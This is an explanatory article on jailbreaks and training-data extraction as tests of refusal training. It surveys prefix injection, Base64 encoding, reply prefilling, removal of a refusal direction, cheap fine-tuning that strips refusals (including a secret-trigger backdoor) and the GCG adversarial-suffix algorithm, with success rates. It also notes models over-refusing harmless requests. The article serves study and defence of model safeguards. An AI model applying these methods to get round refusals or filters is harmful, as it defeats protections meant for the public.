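# Jailbreaks and Training-Data Extraction as Tests of Refusal Training in Generative Models

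## What refusal training, jailbreaks and memorization are

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb, a faked nude picture of a real person, or the full text of a copyrighted novel. Companies apply it late in development, after a much larger stage in which the model learns from text and pictures gathered across the internet. A jailbreak is an input written or computed to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce particular items from its training data. Researchers use both to test refusal training. If a reworded question gets the model to give the bomb instructions, or an odd prompt gets it to reproduce a page of the novel, refusal training did not remove that material from the model.

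### From base model to chatbot

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An image generator also uses weights to turn a description into a picture.

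In pretraining, the first stage, developers show the model examples and adjust its weights when its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is the base model, which has had no refusal training and continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style, as on an exam paper.

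Developers clean the data before training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the image generator inside ChatGPT, describes filters that "reduce" personal information and classifiers that help "prevent or reduce" the use of explicit material. The cautious wording is justified, because filtering at this scale is expensive and makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether a document is harmful often depends on context. For example, virology papers are ordinary science, but a model trained on them may also be better at assisting with a biological weapon.

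The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a conversational one. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers collect sample requests with good replies and train the model further on them. In the next step, preference learning, people rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they rate well. In a variant, another AI model does the rating. Both steps teach the model to refuse, since some sample replies decline the request and raters prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse detection for Google's Gemini models, calls this kind of training the first line of defense against misuse but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all of it.

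A refusal can be partial. OpenAI scores its chat models on "safe completion", which requires only that the reply and any actions stay within policy, so a model can pass by answering the harmless part of a question. OpenAI also measures how often a model refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

### One request, several layers

ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with other software, and both have safeguards. Model-level safeguards, such as refusal training, are built into the model's weights, while system-level safeguards are in the software around it. Many system-level safeguards are safety classifiers, separate models that check prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful.

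Suppose someone asks a chatbot for something its maker prohibits. In a service with the full set of protections, the request meets these layers in turn:

| Layer | What happens there | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier reads the request and may block it before the main model runs | System-level |
| The model | The main model composes a reply, which may be a refusal | Model-level |
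| Output filter | A classifier reads the reply and may withhold it | System-level |
| Account monitoring | Automated tools and staff look for patterns of misuse and may suspend the account | System-level |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. OpenAI describes a similar division of safeguards for its voice model GPT-Live-1, but that model can hand harder work to another model, and the answer then reflects the second model's safety training.

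Image services lean more heavily on the outer layers. By OpenAI's account, a request for a picture first goes to a language model that checks it against policy and can refuse it. A monitoring model then examines all text and images on their way into the generator, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological misuse the company adds later review of conversations and, in some cases, suspension. To test the whole arrangement, OpenAI fed it prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. On sexual content the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. There the filters did nearly all the work, and anyone who saw only the last number would have no idea how the generator behaves without them. (The labels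 came from an automated grader, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors.)

So it matters which layer a test reaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the company's chat model with the production safeguards switched off, and says that they measure "one layer of robustness". Such tests are informative about refusal training but much less so about what a member of the public could get from ChatGPT. Tests through the public service are less informative about refusal training, because a classifier, rather than the model, may have blocked an answer. The layers can also be hard to separate. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, so an account-level signal triggers behavior stored in the model's weights.

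Open-weight models are a simpler case because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's filters or account monitoring. Only the model-level safeguards come with the weights, and the user can alter those by retraining the model. The developer cannot recall the weights after release.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, formally defines the term "jailbreak". An attacker takes a harmful request that the trained model would normally refuse, transforms it and sends the result to the model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the reply fulfills the original request. The judge compares the reply with the original request because the transformed version may disguise what the attacker wanted.

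In a harmless example, a developer trains a cooking assistant never to explain how to make pancakes, so it declines when asked for a recipe. An attacker then asks for a scene from a play in which a cook reads a pancake recipe aloud, and the assistant writes it. If the scene contains quantities and steps that would make pancakes, the jailbreak has worked. If the cook only talks about how good pancakes are, the assistant has stopped refusing but hasn't provided a recipe, and a careful judge counts the jailbreak as a failure.

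If the same theatrical frame also works for waffles, omelettes and everything else on the forbidden list, it is a universal jailbreak, which is one text or technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Universality comes in degrees, and Anthropic treats it as one of four measures of how serious a jailbreak is, since a technique that works on many tasks can help an attacker with every step of a harmful project. If the frame also works on another company's assistant, the attack transfers.

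Attacks also differ in the access they require. With black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and reads replies, as any customer does. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would affect the probability of a given reply. The attacker can use these gradients to search systematically for prompts that make that reply more likely. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a prompt on an open model with white-box access and then tries it on a closed one.

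The usual measure is the attack success rate. Give each of N attempts a score S of 1 if the judge finds a success and 0 if not. The rate is the average:

α = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Xu and colleagues measure transfer by running prompts made for one model (the source) on another (the target) and dividing the success rate on the target by the success rate on the source. If 60 of 100 prompts work on the source and 15 work on the target, the transfer ratio is 0.25.

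A success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. If an attack had an independent 1% chance of working each time, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and some requests may fail every time, but more attempts still generally raise the chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore reports some results for Astra against a budget of n attempts and counts the model as safe only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them judged attacks by success rate alone, without measuring whether an attack works consistently from run to run or carries over to other models.

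### Memorization and extraction

Personal data and copyrighted text raise a slightly different problem. A model can work out a pancake recipe from general knowledge of cooking, but not a particular person's phone number or a page of a particular novel. If it produces either of these at length and without help from the prompt, the information was in its weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper making this argument.

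Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form, and the piece is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. Extraction requires memorization, but a model can have memorized a text that no one manages to extract.

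The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. For a 50-token passage, a probability of 0.99 per token gives about a 60% chance of producing the whole passage. At 0.5 per token, which is still a confident guess at the next word of a novel, the chance is around one in a quadrillion. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, assigned to passages from books in its training data and to similar text that was not in that data. For some books, even a 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ was more likely than the comparison with unseen text could explain. By that comparison the model had memorized the passage, although nobody could sample enough replies to see it appear.

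A failed extraction attempt is no evidence that the text is absent. A match can also mislead, most obviously when the prompt supplies the text, because a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it whether or not it saw that sentence in training. Short matches can be coincidence, so researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens.

### Removed, or only less likely to appear?

Refusal training could in principle remove a dangerous capability or a memorized page from a model's weights, or it could leave it there and make it less likely to appear in a reply. Someone chatting with the model can't tell which has happened until an input elicits the material.

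Open-weight models allow a more direct look, because some developers publish the base model alongside the trained one. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares the two for Llama 3.1 405B. The base model readily reproduced text from books, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced almost none. Further training on Haruki Murakami's novels then brought most of it back, including text from books by other writers, which suggests that the text had been in the model all along. Cooper disputes how much came back, arguing that the study's main measure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words and because the prompts contained detailed plot summaries that may have leaked the wording. But Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are real reproduction, and regards it as well established that further training can bring out memorized text.

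Companies face the same ambiguity when they measure a model's knowledge. OpenAI scored Astra at 63.33% on 60 questions about the practical side of making biological weapons. Counting every refusal or partial answer as correct raised the score to 90.00%. The higher score is an upper bound, because full answers to some of those questions might have been wrong. Still, the gap is wide enough that OpenAI does not treat a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and for its most dangerous categories it also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model.

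Refusal training is brittle if small changes to the input defeat it, such as rewording the request, switching languages or adding stray characters, while the request itself stays the same. A model might keep a dangerous capability in its weights but refuse so consistently that no prompt brings it out. Its refusals would not be brittle, even if retraining could undo them. Brittleness can also change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research up to December 2025, found that the success rate of attacks on safeguards was falling but still relatively high. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor.

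The evidence on both questions comes from different kinds of work. Theorists ask what training of this kind could guarantee, and experimenters look inside open models for whatever produces a refusal. Others attack models from outside, using strings found by computation or ordinary language. Work on image generators includes attempts to edit a subject out of the weights, which directly tests removal. Extraction studies compare output with known books, web pages and photographs, and a long match can establish that a model stored a particular item. Developers try to build stronger refusals or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Red teams, people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, test whole services with the filters on. Misuse reports, court findings and other records of systems in use show what people outside the laboratory have done, but only where someone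 noticed.

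## Why refusal training leaves gaps: theory and experiments inside the model

### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

By early 2023 people were sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media, and OpenAI and Anthropic were updating their models to resist them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that the jailbreaks came from two failure modes created by the way companies train chatbots, rather than from isolated bugs.

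One reason refusal training leaves gaps is competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or continuing the text implausibly. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt tells the model to open its reply with a set phrase of cheerful agreement. The model's training to follow instructions favors using the phrase because it is harmless, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text.

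The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes a far wider range of text than refusal training, so a model can have abilities that its refusal training didn't cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, presumably because its pretraining data included plenty of it from the web. Its refusal training probably contained few or no Base64 requests. When Wei and colleagues encoded a harmful request in Base64, GPT-4 sometimes decoded it and answered.

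The researchers tried 30 methods, a few of them controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with black-box access. The 32 test requests came from the two companies' own red-teaming and were hard to get answered because the companies had drawn on such requests in their safety training. Without any disguise, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. Prefix injection worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude, while Base64 worked on 34% and 38%. The best combination of methods worked on 94% of requests with GPT-4, and the best one for Claude worked on 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On another 317 requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data, at least one of the three best methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

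The control experiments test the explanation better than high success rates, which do not support it by themselves. Changing the injected opening to a plain "Hello!" cut the success of prefix injection on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. Another method, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of requests, but it worked on none when its rules were reversed to encourage apologies. Base64 gave the clearest evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to the encoded requests, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand them and so gave harmful answers to only 3%.

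The results on Claude also show how narrow a repair can be. Every role-play attack failed, probably because Anthropic had trained against them, but other methods still worked. The model even refused a harmless request in the same role-play setting.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. Preference training, as OpenAI had described it for an earlier model, penalizes drifting too far from the base model, so its objective includes a trade-off between safety and plausible text. Wei and colleagues also thought safeguards would have to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

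Their evidence was indirect because they had no access to either model's weights or training data. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, and the percentages don't carry over to current models. Later research still uses the two failure modes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for instance, tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two failure modes as a leading hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are insufficiently understood.

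### The first few words of a reply

When a model's weights are open, researchers can measure what refusal training changed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They first noticed that the refusals were very uniform. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

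The researchers then gave the base models the same kind of start, writing "I apologize, but I cannot" at the beginning of each reply and letting the model continue. The share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. In the ordinary text that base models learn from, someone who has just written "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to explain how to do what was asked. So a developer could get a model that looks safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

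To find out whether real training had taken this shortcut, the researchers fed the chat model and the base model the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and compared their predictions at each position. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. In both families, the result was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, which means the chat model then predicted the next token much as the base model did.

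Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and offer a plausible explanation for it. In instruction tuning, people write sample refusals, and nobody naturally writes one that starts by giving the bomb instructions and then refuses to continue. In preference learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

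The practical test was to write the first few tokens of a harmful answer into the model's reply and let it continue. As the number of supplied tokens rose, the attack success rate went from near zero to over 50%. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this. Customers of a closed model can do it only if the interface allows it, as Anthropic's did in 2024. Prefix injection has a similar effect by asking the model to begin with a given opening, and adversarial suffixes usually do so by making an agreeable opening more probable.

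Two small models from 2023 and early 2024 are limited evidence for a claim about refusal training in general, but newer results are consistent with it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Across three models, a standard form of preference learning scored 3.3 on average, while a method whose effect extended further into the reply scored 9.0.

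Models that show the shallow effect still carry information about whether a reply is harmful, but that information has little effect on the next word. In an experiment described in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took a partly written reply, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal state at that point. The further into the reply they did this, the easier it was to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply.

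### A direction that carries refusal

A language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. The list is often several thousand numbers long, and each layer uses it and adds to it. One can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing.

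They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. At each layer they averaged the harmful cases, averaged the harmless ones and subtracted:

r = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless)

This gave a set of candidates, one for each layer and token position. A separate batch of requests showed which candidate best switched refusals off and on without disturbing much else. Scaling the chosen r to length one gives r̂, and the following projection removes it from an activation x:

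x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is the extent of the activation x along the refusal direction r̂. Subtracting r̂ multiplied by this number from x leaves an activation with no component in that direction. For example, if activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction lay along the first axis, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The researchers applied this subtraction at every layer and every token.

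They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Without changes, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

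An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent and needs no examples of harmful answers. The researchers estimate that it costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. They checked the largest model in each family on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and no score changed by more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This is strong evidence that refusal training had suppressed the content of the unsafe answers rather than removed it, because deleting one direction could hardly have supplied that content.

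The attack did not always work so well. On a different set of 159 requests, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% when it ran with its default system prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, and this one contained safety rules. Someone who has the model's weights can leave it out, but the gap shows that the single edit did not disable everything that kept the model from complying.

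Later work found that many directions can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions with the desired effects on refusal, instead of averaging activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is a set of directions built from a few basic ones, and every direction in it can control refusal. They also found independent directions, meaning that removing one did not change how strongly another appeared at any layer. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these independent directions jailbroke the model more often than removing the single direction that Arditi and colleagues' method gives.

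*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Their directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording and style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or impossible. A single direction is therefore too simple an account of how refusal works, but it is close to an accurate description of what an attacker needs.

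It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two, finding one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Like the finding about harmful replies in progress, this indicates that at least some failures occur between recognizing harm and responding to it.

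Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects the refusal direction to the uniform openings that Qi and colleagues noticed. If every sample refusal starts with the same word, every example pushes the model's activations in much the same way. A quantity called stable rank measures how spread out those pushes are. For the first words of the training refusals it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

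A training set whose refusals all open the same way scores 1, and one with ten equally common openings scores 10. A set as repetitive as Llama-2-7B-Chat's own refusals, at least 96.1% of which begin with "I", would score no more than 1.04. The only evidence so far comes from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with a billion weights, in which more varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove by deleting a direction. If this holds for larger models, part of the weakness comes from repetitive phrasing, which developers could change.

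Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary models. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that it mostly held in an open model with 320 billion weights, although some refusals survived every edit they tried. Only the companies can run the experiment on closed models, and their training may differ in ways that affect the result.

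### Removing refusals with ten examples

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, partly gets around that limit. In 2023 OpenAI sold it as a service for its closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers uploaded examples and got back a customized model without seeing the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) uploaded ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. On 330 separate test requests, the share of fully harmful replies rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

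They repeated the experiment with other data and with Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 about obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
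| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.)

Fine-tuning on ten examples can change a model's readiness to answer, but it cannot teach the model the content needed to answer 11 categories of prohibited request, so that content must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning that brings out memorized books supports the same inference. The figures depend on another model, GPT-4, which scored how far each reply broke the rules and fulfilled the request. Those scores do not establish whether the instructions would work.

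Screening uploaded data is not enough. The obedience examples trained the model to take on an identity that puts following instructions first, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. The ordinary datasets are in one way more worrying, because a company could weaken its chatbot's refusals without meaning to. Mixing 100 sample refusals into the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before customization. Testing the customized model before release would not catch everything. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version that gave harmful replies to 4.2% of plain requests but 63.3% of requests followed by a few secret trigger words.

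The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing and expected it to change the service, so these numbers apply to the safeguards of 2023. They are still valuable because they come from a commercial closed model, and most other evidence about changing a model's weights comes from open ones.

The 2024 study of opening words offers an explanation for why so little training is enough to undo refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked it step by step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where the original safety training had also made its largest changes. This overlap is stronger evidence than the speed of the change, because fine-tuning can quickly change many other behaviors of a model.

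### Can a long enough prompt always succeed?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no training that makes a behavior unlikely without eliminating it can hold up against every possible prompt. This result is more general than those of experiments, which can show that particular models fail.

They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

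P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text and P₊ produces well-behaved text. One can think of them as what the model learned from different sources, such as abusive and polite forums. The weight w is P₋'s share of the mixture before any prompt, and safety training makes it small.

A prompt changes the balance. If it contains sentences that P₋ would be more likely to write than P₊, they count as evidence that the text comes from P₋, and the model continues accordingly. Suppose each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by e^β. After n sentences the odds are

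[w / (1 − w)] · e^(βn)

For small w, the odds are even when n is about ln(1/w) / β. If the odds start at one in a million and β is 0.5, each sentence multiplies them by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 27.6. The odds are therefore about 1.2 to 1 after 28 sentences, and nearly 180 to 1 after ten more.

If better training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the break-even point would rise from 28 sentences to 42. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so large gains in ordinary safety produce modest gains against a determined attacker.

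The theorem itself is stated in terms of behavior scores, which run from −1 for very bad sentences to +1 for very good ones. If P₋ has an average score of γ or lower whatever the prompt, where γ is negative, then some prompt brings the whole model's average below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) · [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

In the example, with ε at 0.01, that comes to about 40 sentences. Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defenses. Putting safety text before the conversation means the attacker needs a longer prompt, roughly in proportion to the length of that text. Generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one also lengthens the prompt needed, but only logarithmically. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

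They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Since no one can separate the bad part from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences to prompt the original. The original model began to behave the same way after about three sentences. The behaviors were disagreeable personality traits and anti-immigration views, which are very different from weapons instructions. β was also about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model. This hints that safety training may make a bad behavior rarer but easier to single out, though they offer this only as a conjecture.

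The theorem applies to a real chatbot only to the extent that its assumptions hold. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the proof requires a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part, so that each further sentence adds evidence. A model that returned to refusing whatever text came before would have no such part, and training that deepens refusals aims at roughly that. The theorem also doesn't apply if w is exactly zero, but no one knows how to verify that for a large model.

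An attacker also has to find the prompt. The proof builds it from sentences taken from P₋, which someone attacking a closed model does not have. A badly behaved open model might serve as a substitute, as the fine-tuned copy did in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't limit how many attempts or how much computing it would take to find a working prompt that way. The theorem also covers only the model itself, with fixed weights. In a deployed service, 40 sentences of bad behavior would first have to get past an input filter.

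### Limits on filters

Filters also have theoretical limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered an input filter whose designers can query the model but cannot see inside it. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, and it must run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues point out that if it were not much faster, it could be used in place of the model.

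Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are used in cryptography to hide a message behind a long calculation. In the classic version, the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

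The attacker in the proof locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt, which is possible because a language model's random word choices can encode a message. The target model recovers the puzzle from the wording, takes the time to solve it and follows the instruction. A filter with much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result holds for every filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of feasible computing.

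A further theorem shows that for any model there is another model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient output filter can separate the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

These results show that some models defeat every filter of the given kind, but not that GPT-6 or Claude does. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, and no ordinary chatbot looks for puzzles in its users' choice of words. The proofs therefore don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that external filters cannot make an AI system safe. The theorem about answers also matters only where harm is hard to recognize, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A filter can often catch plain instructions for making a bomb, even if the prompt looked innocent.

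The difference in computing power is a realistic assumption, however. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 test, for example, a filter built on GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have reliably read encoded requests that GPT-4 could answer. A developer could pay for a stronger filter, or block whatever the filter cannot read and accept some false alarms. A developer could also use a classifier that reads the model's activations, which the theorem does not cover because it applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. Such a classifier could use the signs of harm that researchers have found in the activations, including some that remain when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

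## Attack suffixes found by optimization

A chat model that begins its response by agreeing to a harmful request will often go on to answer it. Anyone with white-box access can therefore treat jailbreaking as a numerical problem and search for text that makes such an opening probable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm that made this practical. The algorithm leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, typically 20 tokens that look like gibberish. Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against chat models. One difficulty is that text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't change a word slightly, as it can the color of a pixel.

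### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a target, the opening the attacker wants in the model's reply. The attacker does not specify the rest of the reply. For the cooking assistant that never explains pancakes, the target might be "Sure, here is how to make pancakes." The target repeats the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless, and the model would agree to that instead.

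The loss measures how unlikely the target is:

L = −ln p(target | request + suffix) = −Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the target, given the request, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. The chance of producing all three is 0.8%, and the loss is 4.83. If replacing one token of the suffix raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the chance rises to 24% and the loss falls to 1.43. Most of the original loss came from the first token, as one would expect if safety training acts mainly on the opening words.

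The difficulty is finding that replacement. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single replacements, too many to test at every step. GCG narrows them down as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix and compute the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible replacement at every position.
2. For each of the 20 positions, list the 256 replacements that look most promising. This leaves 5,120 candidates.
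3. Choose 512 of them at random, and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to the first step.

The third step is needed because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds per suffix, or about 256,000 tests.

An older method, AutoPrompt, works much like GCG but picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. This small difference had a large effect. When the two methods were tested on making the chat version of Llama 2 7B produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded with 3% of the strings and GCG with 57%.

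### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix computed for one request may not work on another. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests, each with its own target:

L(total) = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ

Suppose two requests each have a loss of 4.83. One replacement would change the losses to 1.43 and 6.50, and another to 3.20 and 3.40. The first replacement gives the first request a lower loss, but the algorithm keeps the second because its total loss is lower, at 6.60 against 7.93. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with a single request and adding the next one only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

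The algorithm can also add losses across models, and if the models divide text into the same tokens, it can add their gradients too. The search then favors replacements that work on all of them. The attacker hopes the resulting suffix exploits something these models share with models the attacker can't inspect.

Zou and colleagues first optimized a suffix on 25 requests for a single model and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and on 84% with Llama 2 7B. They then computed suffixes on two Vicuna models, and another on those two plus two models called Guanaco, and sent them to commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded in 2023:

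| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
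| At least one of these four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

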